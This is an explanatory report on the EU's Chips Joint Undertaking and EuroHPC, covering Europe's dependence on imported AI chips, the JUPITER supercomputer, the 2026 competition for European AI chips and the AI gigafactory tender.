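# The Chips Joint Undertaking, EuroHPC and Europe's dependence on imported AI chips

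## Where Europe's AI chips come from, and which EU body does what

The Chips Joint Undertaking (Chips JU) and the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) are European Union bodies that spend public money on computing hardware. In a joint undertaking, the European Commission, participating states and industry pool money for one field of research or infrastructure. The Chips JU supports the supply of chips by funding semiconductor research, chip design and pilot lines, which are small production facilities for testing new processes. The EuroHPC JU acquires supercomputers and is responsible for the AI Factories, publicly funded centres built around such machines, and for the much larger AI gigafactories now planned.

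A shortage of European hardware motivates the work of both the Chips Joint Undertaking and EuroHPC. AI models train and run on AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for the calculations these models need. American companies design nearly all the accelerators in European data centres, and Asian factories make them. European officials discuss this as a problem of technological sovereignty or, more narrowly, compute sovereignty, meaning the ability to obtain and use computing power that no foreign government or supplier can withhold or dictate the terms of.

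Writers disagree on how much domestic supply this needs, and the Commission has had difficulty answering too. In June 2026 it proposed a law to replace the 2023 EU Chips Act. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, had given the first version of the proposal's assessment a negative opinion in January, according to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026). Among other things, the Board wanted a clearer definition of how much sovereignty the Commission sought for each type of chip. It accepted a revised version in March, with reservations.

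### The supply chain of an AI accelerator

Nvidia, the market leader in AI accelerators, and its rival AMD are American "fabless" companies, which means they design chips and pay another company to make them. They lay out the circuits with software from a few suppliers, chiefly Synopsys and Cadence in the United States and the German-owned Siemens EDA. They can also license ready-made blocks, such as processor cores from Arm, a British company that Japan's SoftBank controls.

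Nvidia also supplies CUDA, the proprietary software that programmers use to run code on its graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of accelerator. According to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Boom Could Undermine Its Own Chip Strategy*, Nvidia supplies most of the GPUs deployed in Europe, and much of the world's AI software depends on CUDA. In the same article, the Brussels think tank CEPS warns of an "Nvidia dependency trap", in which the computers are in Europe but the technology remains tied to one American supplier. Customers who switch suppliers must adapt and retune working code, so a rival chip needs good software as well as good hardware.

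The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. For Nvidia and AMD this is mainly TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC builds each chip on a silicon wafer in many layers. For each layer, it deposits a thin film, projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating and etches away the material the pattern leaves exposed.

Europe contributes most at this stage. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* explains that the Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns. These machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Two German firms supply key parts, with Trumpf making the laser and Zeiss the mirrors. Most of the other tools in an advanced plant come from outside Europe. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *The Next Silicon Decade* (2026) attributes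 deposition, etching and measurement equipment largely to American and Japanese firms.

Europe also contributes research. Imec, a laboratory in Leuven, Belgium, lets companies from around the world develop future chipmaking processes in its cleanrooms. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's invisible hand in the chip race* puts its annual revenue at more than €1.2 billion, most of it from partnerships with private companies. Because Imec is open to foreign companies, a process step developed there may well enter production first in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States.

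Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argues that ASML gives Europe influence over a chokepoint on which American strategy depends. But *Beyond the European Chips Act* (2026), from the Italian foreign-policy institute IAI, points out that ASML's and TSMC's products both contain American intellectual property, which gives Washington a say in where ASML's machines go. The Next Web (2026) notes that the US and Europe now quarrel repeatedly over ASML's sales to China. A European embargo on ASML's machines would also work slowly, since TSMC already has its machines and would suffer mainly when it needed new ones or servicing. The resulting shortage of Nvidia chips would affect European buyers too.

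The processor next needs memory. Ordinary memory chips cannot deliver data fast enough to keep an accelerator busy, so manufacturers stack memory dies and connect them vertically to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, with Micron of the United States third. Europe produces no HBM. Its last large maker of computer memory, Germany's Qimonda, went bankrupt in 2009.

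Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory stacks so closely that they work as one device. They typically sit side by side on a slice of silicon that carries thousands of fine connections between them. closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026) names TSMC and ASE, another Taiwanese company, as the leading suppliers. Europe again supplies tools, with the Dutch company Besi making machines that bond chips together.

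The last stage is the rack, a cabinet of connected processors with its power supply, cooling and network. Europe does have a supplier of complete systems, the French company Bull, which competes with larger American and Asian manufacturers.

### JUPITER, a European supercomputer with American processors

JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, combines these contributions. The EuroHPC JU procured it, and it was the first European computer to reach exascale, a billion billion calculations per second. In November 2026 it ranked fifth in the world.

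The main part of the machine, called the Booster, has 5,884 nodes with four Nvidia GH200 "superchips" each, or 23,536 in all. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026), which describes training a weather model on the machine, gives the same total. Each superchip pairs a 72-core central processor with a GPU that has 96 gigabytes of HBM. Nvidia designed both, using Arm's cores for the central processor, and TSMC made them.

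*JUPITER* (von St. Vieth, 2025), a presentation to other supercomputer operators, describes the machine's node hardware as "All NVIDIA, except the BMC". The BMC, or baseboard management controller, is a small chip that operators use to monitor and restart a node. TOP500's *JUPITER Booster*, the machine's entry in the world ranking, also lists Nvidia as the source of the network, the mathematics library and the software that passes messages between nodes.

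Bull built the 125 racks. The EuroHPC JU's *New JUPITER Module Strengthens Leading Position of Europe's Upcoming Exascale Supercomputer* (2024) describes their assembly in Angers, France, when the company was called Eviden. Europeans integrated the machine, house and run it, and decide who may use it, but they did not design or make the parts that do the calculating.

A second part of JUPITER, for work that needs no GPUs, was meant to change this a little. As late as 2024, the plan was for more than 1,300 nodes with Rhea1, a general-purpose processor from the French company SiPearl. The chip was years late. When it was ready to ship in September 2026, Rißka reported in *Deutscher Supercomputer* that only 162 nodes would have it, while 582 would use AMD processors. TSMC makes Rhea1, which has Arm cores. Rißka expects the chip to match, at best, chips two generations old by the time it is fully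 in service in 2027.

Some of EuroHPC's other large machines depend on AMD instead of Nvidia. LUMI, in Finland, has 2,978 nodes with AMD GPUs, and the American company HPE supplied the whole system. Alice Recoque, the exascale machine due in France in 2027, will get most of its computing power from AMD chips, with SiPearl's next processor in a minor role. Buying from AMD gives EuroHPC a second supplier to bargain with, but the machines are still subject to the same American export law and reliant on the same Taiwanese foundry.

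### How large the dependence is

At a July 2026 workshop for Chips JU applicants, Commission official Ceccarelli (2026), in *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, put Europe's dependence on non-EU AI technology at "~100%", adding that a few foreign suppliers provide practically all the AI chips, racks and complete systems in the continent's data centres. Ceccarelli gave no method for the estimate. It fits the chips EuroHPC has bought but is too high for racks, since Bull built JUPITER's racks.

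In Chips Act 2.0, the European Commission describes the EU as "almost entirely dependent" on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres, including AI chips. The number refers to a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer measures any particular part of the chip, so the cutoff is imprecise. For example, TSMC makes JUPITER's GPUs with a refined version of its 5-nanometre process.

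The Commission states that the EU "produces less than 10%" of the world's semiconductors, but its footnote shows that the data are revenues of companies with headquarters in the EU, across the whole value chain. The total therefore includes ASML's sales of machines but excludes the output of foreign-owned plants in Europe, which makes it a poor guide to how many chips Europe could make in a crisis. The EU's share may well shrink further. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) forecasts that AI-related chips will make up over 70% of the market by 2030, so European chipmakers could keep all their present business in cars and industrial equipment and still lose market share.

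Europe is also short of installed computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) attributed about 75% of the performance in its worldwide dataset to the United States and 15% to China as of March 2025, leaving about a tenth for all other countries, including those in Europe. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers, so these shares are approximate.

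European capacity has grown since, mostly with Nvidia's products. Tech Policy Press lists 13,800 Nvidia GPUs for the French AI company Mistral near Paris and nearly 10,000 for Deutsche Telekom in Munich. The British company Nscale plans to install more than 12,600 for Microsoft at Sines in Portugal and to expand to over 66,000 from 2027, nearly three times as many as JUPITER has. Such projects reduce Europe's shortage of computing power but increase its reliance on Nvidia.

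### What the United States has done with its position

The United States began restricting exports of AI chips in October 2022, targeting China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world, including much of the EU. Its AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three groups. Ten EU states, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, were in a group of 18 close allies that could go on buying largely without limit. The other 17 EU states each faced a ceiling of roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs for 2025 to 2027. They included Poland, Portugal, Austria and Luxembourg, where the EuroHPC JU has its seat.

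Small orders did not count towards the ceiling, and companies from the United States and the favoured allies could apply for separate allowances. The Sines project's planned 66,000 GPUs exceed Portugal's entire ceiling, so the project would have needed one of those allowances, on conditions set by the US government.

The Commission immediately objected that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The episode shows that an American agency could divide the EU's single market by regulation, and that the EU had no part in adopting or withdrawing the rule. It is not evidence of damage to European projects, because the ceilings never applied.

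In an August 2025 joint statement with the United States on a new trade framework, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also agreed to work towards security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". At an assumed $40,000 per accelerator, $40 billion would buy a million accelerators, more than 40 times the number in JUPITER. The statement is not a purchase contract, and private companies rather than the Commission would place most of the orders. Still, the EU has made buying American chips part of its trade policy while the Chips JU funds alternatives to them.

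SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026) reported in June that the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined Pax Silica, a US-led framework for coordinating policy on AI and critical supply chains. SEMI Europe, the chip industry's association, saw this as a sign that EU and US strategies were gradually converging. The Next Web reported that France had publicly criticised the pact as a form of technological colonisation. Membership may well make supply more reliable, but it meets only half of the definition of compute sovereignty given above, because the United States can still set the terms.

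In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese plants, and European carmakers ran short of cheap parts. This supply cut involved neither AI nor the United States, but the Commission cites it in Chips Act 2.0 as one of the shocks behind the proposal.

### The two joint undertakings

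The Chips Joint Undertaking and EuroHPC both get their EU money from Horizon Europe, which funds research, and Digital Europe, which funds deployment. EuroHPC also gets a smaller amount from a third EU programme. Member states and industry contribute too.

| | Chips JU | EuroHPC JU |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Council Regulation 2021/2085, as amended in 2023 alongside the EU Chips Act | Council Regulation 2021/1173, as amended in 2024 for AI Factories and in 2026 for gigafactories; first set up in 2018 |
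| Members | The EU, represented by the Commission; participating states; three electronics industry associations | The EU, represented by the Commission; 38 participating states; three private members |
| EU contribution, 2021–2027 | About €4.2 billion | About €3.1 billion under the 2021 regulation |
| May fund | Semiconductor research, pilot lines, design support, competence centres, quantum chips | Supercomputers and quantum computers, AI Factories and gigafactories, user access and training, research on software and hardware |
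| Proposed after 2027 | Main responsibility for the Chips for Europe Initiative 2.0, either itself or through a successor | Legal mandate already runs to 2033; new money depends on the next EU budget |

The division of labour is less strict in practice. The EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists funding hardware research and fostering a European supply chain as part of the body's mission. The Chips JU is using its 2026 competition for European AI chips to pay AI Factories and cloud companies to buy the winning systems. These purchases are meant to connect two activities that have mostly run separately. EuroHPC needs machines that work on the day they arrive, so it has turned to Nvidia and AMD, while a new European chip company can't show that its machines work until it has a first large customer.

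Funding for both joint undertakings is unsettled after 2027. The Commission's proposed Chips Act 2.0 would add photonic chips, which process light signals, to the Chips JU's work and put more weight on creating demand. But the Commission says it can request the budget for 2028 to 2034 only later. The EuroHPC JU has a longer legal mandate but faces the same difficulty, because the programmes that finance it end in 2027. The Commission has proposed folding Digital Europe into a new European Competitiveness Fund, where chips and supercomputers would compete with other industrial priorities for money.

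## The Chips JU's 2026 competition for European AI chips

In July 2026 the Chips JU opened a competition called "AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure". It pays European companies to build their AI chips into complete computers, and pays European data centres to test those computers and buy the best ones. Applications closed on 23 September. The first projects should start in early 2027 and the last should end 42 months later, in mid-2030.

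### How the competition works

Suppliers compete in two rounds. In the first, Topic A1, up to ten teams get about €1 million each from the EU to build a demonstrator, which is a working circuit board with the team's chip on it. The money does not cover designing the chip. Before applying, entrants had to have reached tape-out, when a finished design goes to a foundry for manufacture, and had to expect their first sample chips by late December 2026. Each team has six months to combine the chip with a board, cooling, connections and software, followed by two months of tests.

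The Chips JU will award the best performers an "AI Compute Excellence Label", and only label holders may enter the second round, Topic A2. In that round, teams will develop full racks and share about €60 million in EU funding. Ceccarelli gave the example of four teams receiving €15 million each. The chip designer must lead the team but can add partners at this stage, such as server makers and cooling specialists.

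Topic B funds the buyers, a single group of up to about 15 organisations from at least three countries, including a public operator of an AI Factory or similar centre and at least two European cloud companies. The group writes the tests, runs them and then buys pods, which are clusters of four or more connected racks. The buyers divide into two or three pools with separate budgets, so a cloud company and an AI Factory can choose different suppliers.

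| Months from start | Suppliers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Build boards and submit them for testing (A1) | Publish the tests by month 2, open the test platform by month 4, report results by month 10 |
| 11–27 | Build racks and submit them for testing (A2) | Adapt the platform to racks by month 22, prepare tenders |
| 27–42 | Deliver, install and tune pods | Buy the pods and run pilots |

All the chips run the same workloads under controlled conditions. The buyers measure throughput (how much work a system gets through), latency (how long a user waits for an answer) and performance per watt. They also look at how well the system scales when they add chips, whether common AI software runs on it, how reliable it is and what it costs.

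However, Ceccarelli's presentation gives no weights for these criteria and no minimum score relative to Nvidia's products. The label goes to the best entrants, so if few companies enter, a system could win it and still be much worse than what the same buyers can order from Nvidia.

The EU is contributing about €140 million across the three topics. The Chips JU expects participating states to match this, which would bring public funding to up to €280 million, depending on national budgets. Under Topic B, the EU covers 25% of a for-profit company's costs, or 35% if the company is small or medium-sized, so a large cloud company must still pay half of its costs even if its government matches the EU's share.

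Topic B has €70 million of EU money, of which up to €10 million can go on testing and administration. Full national matching would leave about €130 million for hardware. An Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs costs very roughly €3.5 million, so at that price the money would buy about 37 racks with some 2,700 accelerators, about a ninth of the number in JUPITER. The cloud companies' own contributions could raise the total, but the installations are still pilots.

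### What counts as a European chip

In its work programme, *Activities Launched in 2026 for the Chips for Europe Initiative Part*, the Chips JU first planned a simpler, single €100 million project in which public computing centres would hire chip companies to develop prototypes. About ten companies would get contracts of around €2 million each, and three or four of them would then get contracts of around €20 million each. Designs could be less mature than the final rules require. Contractors would do roughly 70% of the research and development in the EU, and could use a non-EU foundry "where justified and with export-control safeguards".

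This was still the plan in May 2026, when the Technical University of Denmark's briefing *Chips JU webinar* (2026) listed one €100 million project. By July the Chips JU had split the project into separate streams for suppliers and buyers, brought in cloud companies as buyers and raised the EU budget. It had also changed the entry test, which, according to Ceccarelli's presentation, requires a chip taped out "at a commercial foundry", wherever that foundry is.

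The chip designer must be established in the EU and hold the intellectual property for its chip. A company under foreign control may still take part if it gives security guarantees. Teams must keep test data in the EU, but they may pay non-EU subcontractors for specialised services that are hard to find there. A chip can count as European even if its designer is foreign-owned or the chip is made outside the EU.

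Jotunn8, an AI processor from the French company VSORA, would appear to qualify under these rules because the architecture is VSORA's own, even though much of the chip comes from elsewhere. According to DIGITIMES's *GUC showcases VSORA Jotunn8 AI processor at TSMC Europe Symposium*, the Taiwanese company GUC took the design from netlist to manufacturing. A netlist is a list of a chip's circuit elements and the connections between them, so GUC did the physical layout and managed production. It also supplied the links between the dies and the interface to the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC makes the chip with a 5-nanometre process and packages it.

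A data centre that bought Jotunn8 would no longer depend on Nvidia's prices, software or decisions about which customers to serve first, but it would still depend on TSMC, imported memory and, indirectly, the US government. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department told foundries to presume that large advanced chips, including European designs, are restricted AI processors unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches for them.

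The Chips JU had little choice but to allow foreign-owned foundries, because no European-owned foundry makes chips at 5 nanometres and requiring one would have excluded every competitive design. The competition can therefore produce a European alternative to Nvidia, but replacing TSMC would need a different programme.

### The likely entrants

The Chips JU had apparently not published the list of applicants or the results by early December 2026. VSORA, Axelera of the Netherlands, Openchip of Spain and SiPearl of France have come up most often in European plans for AI hardware.

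VSORA looks like the best fit. Its chip, designed for data centres, has taped out and does only inference, which means running a trained model. *VSORA History* explains that the company stayed out of the market for training chips because Nvidia dominates it, and that it moved from a 7-nanometre design to 5 nanometres after a visit from TSMC in 2023. Peddie, in *Vsora shifts from vehicles to data center AI inferencing*, puts its total funding at about $66 million, which is very little for a company making a chip of this size.

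Sources disagree on the chip's schedule. In an announcement on Design & Reuse, the company promised full volume production in the first quarter of 2026, but *VSORA History* forecast only the first silicon for that quarter. GUC exhibited the chip in May, and VSORA does not seem to have confirmed volume production since.

Axelera has more money and more customers. The European Innovation Council's *Congratulations to Axelera AI, securing more than €200 million funding* (2026) reports over 500 customers and describes the €200 million-plus investment as the largest ever in an EU AI chip company. Its new chip, Europa, is also for inference, and Samsung makes it. The reporter Sterling says the intended customers are industrial users, such as a factory that analyses images from many cameras at once. This is a different market from AI data centres that run large language models.

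The table compares both chips with Nvidia's. The specifications for Europa come from the encyclopedia entry *Axelera AI* and those for Jotunn8 from VSORA, via DataCentreNews UK.

| Chip | Foundry | Peak speed, trillion 8-bit operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelera Europa | Samsung | 629 | 64 GB |
| Nvidia GPU in JUPITER | TSMC | about 2,000 | 96 GB |
| VSORA Jotunn8 | TSMC | 3,200 | 288 GB |
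| Nvidia B200 | TSMC | about 4,500 | up to 192 GB |
| Nvidia Rubin, new in 2026 | TSMC | about 17,500 | 288 GB |

Jotunn8's peak speed is higher than that of the GPUs in JUPITER but less than a fifth of Rubin's. Peak speed is a poor guide to useful work, because processors spend much of their time waiting for data. VSORA says that its chip achieves more than half its peak in practice and uses half as much energy as leading chips. If so, it could be good value despite the lower peak. The A1 tests would be a chance to check the company's claims independently.

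Europa's main handicap in running language models is its slow memory. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a chip must read most of the model from memory. Europa reads 200 gigabytes per second, so it can produce about seven tokens per second for a single user with a 30-gigabyte model. Each of JUPITER's GPUs reads about 4,000 gigabytes per second, enough for about 130 tokens per second. Serving many users at once raises the total output of both chips, but Europa would still do badly on a benchmark built around large language models.

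Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who test AI hardware for the newsletter SemiAnalysis, write that a company's first-generation AI chips are generally not competitive. They make an exception for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first inference chip, which they rank ahead of the rest of the industry. OpenAI and the American chip company Broadcom took it from first hires to tape-out in about 16 months. OpenAI had the advantage of designing for models it already ran and being its own guaranteed customer.

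Topic B is supposed to give European designers something similar. Ceccarelli told buyers that they would "shape what gets built". But the entrants had to tape out by September 2026, and the buyers will publish their tests in 2027. By then the designers will still be able to change the board, software and rack, but not the processor.

Buying starts only in month 27, around spring 2029, and none of the three topics pays for a new chip before then. A company that enters with 2026 silicon will have to finance a successor privately or sell a three-year-old chip. Nvidia now releases a new generation every year or two, so by then the competition will be a successor to Rubin.

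### EuroHPC's own processor projects

Like the Chips JU, EuroHPC is an EU body that pays for European processors. It has funded chip design for years as part of its mission to foster a European supply chain.

The older of its two main projects, the European Processor Initiative, began in December 2018 with about €80 million of EU research money. A second phase followed in 2022 with about €70 million from EuroHPC and the participating states. The project aimed to develop a general-purpose processor, which became SiPearl's Rhea1, and accelerators based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions that anyone can use without a licence from Arm. In 2021, GlobalFoundries made samples of a RISC-V test accelerator with a 22-nanometre process. The samples were useful for research but far from a commercial AI chip.

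SiPearl hoped to launch Rhea1 in 2022, but the chip taped out only in July 2025, on a 6-nanometre TSMC process. By the time it could ship, JUPITER's planners had largely replaced it with AMD processors. Topic B protects suppliers more, because buyers can spend the money only on systems that have come through the European competition. This also reduces the pressure on a late or mediocre supplier.

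Rhea1 is not an AI accelerator, so SiPearl could hardly win Topic A1 with it alone. But an AI rack also needs general-purpose processors to manage the accelerators, and SiPearl could supply those. Stroh (2026), in *Semidynamics and SiPearl partner on AI platform*, reports that SiPearl is working with Semidynamics, a Spanish AI chip designer, on a rack-scale inference system for AI Factories and gigafactories. Such a partnership would suit the A2 round.

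EuroHPC's newer project is DARE (Digital Autonomy with RISC-V in Europe), led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center with 38 partners. Its three-year first phase began in March 2025 with a budget of €240 million. DARE is developing three chiplets, small dies that manufacturers combine in one package. Openchip is responsible for a vector accelerator, which suits both scientific computing and AI. Axelera is responsible for an AI inference chip, and Codasip for a general-purpose processor. Codasip put itself up for sale in July 2025.

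Axelera's chiplet, Titania, is meant for AI Factories. Design & Reuse's *Axelera AI Secures up to €61.6 Million Grant* (2025) names EuroHPC and member states as the funders. The grant is four times what an A2 team might get from the EU for a whole rack, and is probably closer to what it costs to develop a data-centre chip.

The two joint undertakings' schedules are poorly aligned. Sterling gives 2027 for Titania, while *Axelera AI Secures up to €61.6 Million Grant*, a company announcement carried by the University of Bristol, gives a 2028 target for deployment. To enter Topic A1 with Titania, Axelera would have had to tape out the chip by September 2026. Otherwise, it could enter only with Europa, and a chip that EuroHPC is funding for AI Factories would be ineligible for the competition that pays AI Factories to buy European chips. Openchip probably has the same problem, since its accelerator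 belongs to the same phase of DARE. Openchip will also need a foreign-owned foundry if it wants an advanced process.

A second competition around 2028 could admit both chips. Without one, EuroHPC will have paid to develop processors with no reserved customer.

### More designers, or more customers

The EU is also trying to increase the number of chip designers. In November 2026 it launched a €525 million initiative under the Chips Act. Euronews' *Europe is betting €525 million on chip design start-ups* (2026) notes that European firms earn less than 1% of global revenues in the segment the initiative targets.

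The money supports a design platform, which gives start-ups online access to design software, ready-made circuit blocks and engineers who can guide them to tape-out. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), by May 2026 the Chips JU had chosen a team to run the platform, specialist teams to advise users and a contractor for the cloud system. It was still negotiating with the main suppliers of design software, and the Commission expected the first full-scale facilities by the end of the year.

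Start-ups need this help because the software and circuit blocks are expensive and each supplier negotiates separately. But the platform will make some start-ups more reliant on American tools. In May 2025 the United States stopped the three main suppliers from selling design software to China for about six weeks, and Siemens EDA had to comply even though its owner is German. The Chips JU also funds open-source design tools, but these are far from able to handle a leading-edge AI chip. A company that starts work on the platform now will probably need several years to reach tape-out, so the initiative can only supply entrants for later competitions.

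More money is available to young companies than before. The Commission reports that one part of its Chips Fund invested its full €300 million in 24 start-ups within two years, mostly as equity. Finding customers is harder than raising money. The British company Graphcore raised about $700 million to compete with Nvidia but sold few chips, and SoftBank bought it in 2024.

Joonas Mikkilä of Technology Industries of Finland, a trade association, argues in Evertiq's *Europe’s Chips Act 2.0 must start with demand* (2026) that policy should begin with customers. Companies do not build advanced chip plants in Europe without orders, and customers will not design chips for European plants that cannot yet make them. Mikkilä proposes supporting chip design at firms that build cloud, telecoms and defence systems and pooling their demand, with manufacturing to follow. The association's members would benefit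 from this, but the proposed order is plausible.

The Commission's proposed Chips Act 2.0 moves in this direction with "grand challenges", large projects that take a technology from research to early industrial use. One would develop processors and accelerators for a European cloud and AI system. This challenge could use innovation procurement, in which public buyers order products that are not yet on the market. Another might aim for 100 start-ups to tape out chips by 2035. Ceccarelli used the same term for the Chips JU competition, which is in effect a trial run. Mikkilä welcomes the new instruments but finds them "loosely defined", and the annexes support this criticism, since they contain no budgets or purchase commitments for the challenges. The processors would be designed in the EU but made there only "where appropriate", so the proposal, like the Chips JU, leaves open which foundries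 would make them.

Purchases on the scale of Topic B would use almost none of a European plant's capacity. If each of the 2,700 accelerators estimated above needed four large dies, and each wafer yielded 60 dies, the order would take 180 wafers, fewer than a large plant processes in a day.

The planned gigafactories would be much bigger customers, but they will choose their suppliers too early to use the competition's results. The EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets deadlines of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027, months before the first A1 results. The Commission has already signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the bidders get chips, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. At least one bid, from the ÆTHER consortium, includes European chips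 from Axelera and SiPearl, according to ServerNews' *Европейские ИИ-гигафабрики ÆTHER получат суверенные чипы Axelera и SiPearl* (2026).

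## EuroHPC's AI Factories and the gigafactory tender

The EuroHPC JU has been setting up AI Factories since 2024 to open its supercomputers to companies that develop AI. Its *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a June presentation for potential bidders, reports 19 factories in 16 countries and a total investment of €2.6 billion. Each factory combines a supercomputer with data, training and technical support, which start-ups and small companies get for free. Thirteen "antennas" link users elsewhere to one of these supercomputers.

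JUPITER is by far the largest machine. EuroHPC rates it as equal to about 24,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 GPU model that the industry still uses for comparison. The AI Factories in Barcelona and Bologna also run on Nvidia GPUs, but Barcelona's MareNostrum 5 has only 4,480 of them. A machine of that size, shared among many projects, is useful for training specialised models but too small to train models that compete with those of the leading American developers.

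Alice Recoque, which will serve the French AI Factory from 2027, shows that a European buyer can do without Nvidia even for a top-end machine. Bull is building it around AMD's MI430X, a GPU designed for both AI and the high-precision arithmetic of scientific simulations. Nvidia has designed its recent chips more for the low-precision arithmetic that AI needs, which gave AMD an advantage in simulation. The gigafactories are for AI rather than simulation, so AMD will not have the same advantage there.

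### How the gigafactory tender works

On 30 July 2026 the EuroHPC JU invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories. A consortium of companies and investors must finance, build and run each site. EuroHPC and the participating states promise to buy some of its computing time once it is working.

Regulation 2026/150, in force since January, allowed either a contribution to the cost of the computers or guaranteed purchases of equivalent value. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the digital policy think tank Open Future, notes that EuroHPC chose purchases. Taxpayers therefore pay nothing for a site that never opens, but the consortium must raise all the construction money itself.

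The table gives the main terms from the EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). The first-phase minimums of 25,000 and 40,000 accelerators are unchanged from the June presentation.

| | Medium gigafactory | Large gigafactory |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum in phase 1, H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum in phase 2, H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power for computing in phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
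| EU purchases in phase 1, per site | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU purchases in phase 2, per site, not yet secured | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The minimums are in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips can be much smaller. EuroHPC weights each chip by a performance score, which is 1 for the H100 and 7.26 for Nvidia's new Rubin GPU in a 72-GPU rack. A consortium could reach 75,000 with about 10,300 Rubin GPUs in 144 racks, fewer than half as many as JUPITER has. News reports of 75,000 or 100,000 processors per site are misleading.

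The power requirement seems to be based on an earlier generation of hardware. It works out at 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for a medium site, which is about right for H100s with their servers but several times what Rubin racks would need. Bidders may justify a lower figure, but if they build the full power supply, it will support far more computing capacity than the minimum.

EuroHPC also gives larger bids more points, up to a limit. For a medium site, the limit is 50,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 100,000 in phase 2. For a large site, it is 70,000 in phase 1 and 200,000 in phase 2.

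### Working through the money

For phase 1, the EU has committed €400 million for the four medium sites and €600 million for the three large ones, or €1 billion in all. Phase 2 could add €1.6 billion for the medium sites and €2.4 billion for the large ones. Participating states must at least match each amount, so public purchases could reach €10 billion. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that officials expect this to attract at least €20 billion of private investment, bringing the programme's headline total to €30 billion.

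That total combines investment with later revenue. Public buyers will pay their €10 billion quarterly over five years, starting when a site opens, so the consortia must first borrow or invest that amount as well.

Only the phase 1 funding is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034 and, according to EuroHPC, on the creation of its own successor. The contracts do not oblige the EU to pay for an expansion if that money does not become available.

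A second limit caps the EU's purchases at each site at 17% of the consortium's spending on computing infrastructure, which excludes the building and running costs. If national contributions match the EU's, public purchases can reach about a third of that spending.

To receive the full €100 million in phase 1, a medium gigafactory must spend about €590 million on computing infrastructure. The minimum infrastructure, about 48 Rubin racks, would probably cost about €290 million, assuming €6 million per rack including networking and storage. The EU could then buy only about €50 million of computing time. A consortium that wanted the full €100 million would have to build roughly twice the minimum.

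To receive the full EU amount over both phases, a medium site needs about €2.9 billion of computing infrastructure and a large one needs €5.9 billion. EuroHPC's estimate for a whole gigafactory is at least €4–5 billion. The funding cap may therefore affect the size of the sites more than the official minimums do.

Public buyers will use only a small part of the capacity. In phase 1 they can spend up to €200 million at a medium site, or €40 million a year. At an assumed price of €1.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, that pays for about 3,000 H100-equivalents running all year, an eighth of the minimum capacity. The consortium must find other customers for the rest.

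### Bidders and deadlines

When the Commission asked for informal expressions of interest in 2025, it received 76, covering 60 possible sites. Formal bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October, the deadline moved to 3 December after no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026).

Bidders for large public contracts usually submit at the last moment, so the lack of bids three weeks before a deadline is weak evidence of low interest. National budgets were a more serious obstacle. On 5 November the EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium gigafactories again, to 4 February 2027, so that all member states could complete their budget procedures and commit their money. It kept the 3 December deadline for large ones. Anyone who had already submitted or drafted a bid had to enter it again.

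A consortium can hardly bid without knowing how much its host state will pay. Under the plan EuroHPC presented in June, states' commitments were to become binding six weeks before the deadline. For medium gigafactories, that binding date would now be 24 December.

Agence Europe reports that 18 member states have signed the procurement agreement. Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are taking part in the competition for large gigafactories. The Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland are taking part in the competition for medium ones, and eight more states are contributing money to it. France has promised to order €100 million of computing time for public bodies, including hospitals and research organisations, from a site on its territory.

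Several bids are public:

- Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda have formed AI Gigafactory Northern. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, lists sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia, with a Swedish site still to come. The four countries are all backing medium gigafactories, so this group presumably has until February.
- Portugal is backing a bid at Sines, with up to €200 million of public money for computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). The head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce told the Portuguese press that bureaucracy was German investors' main worry.
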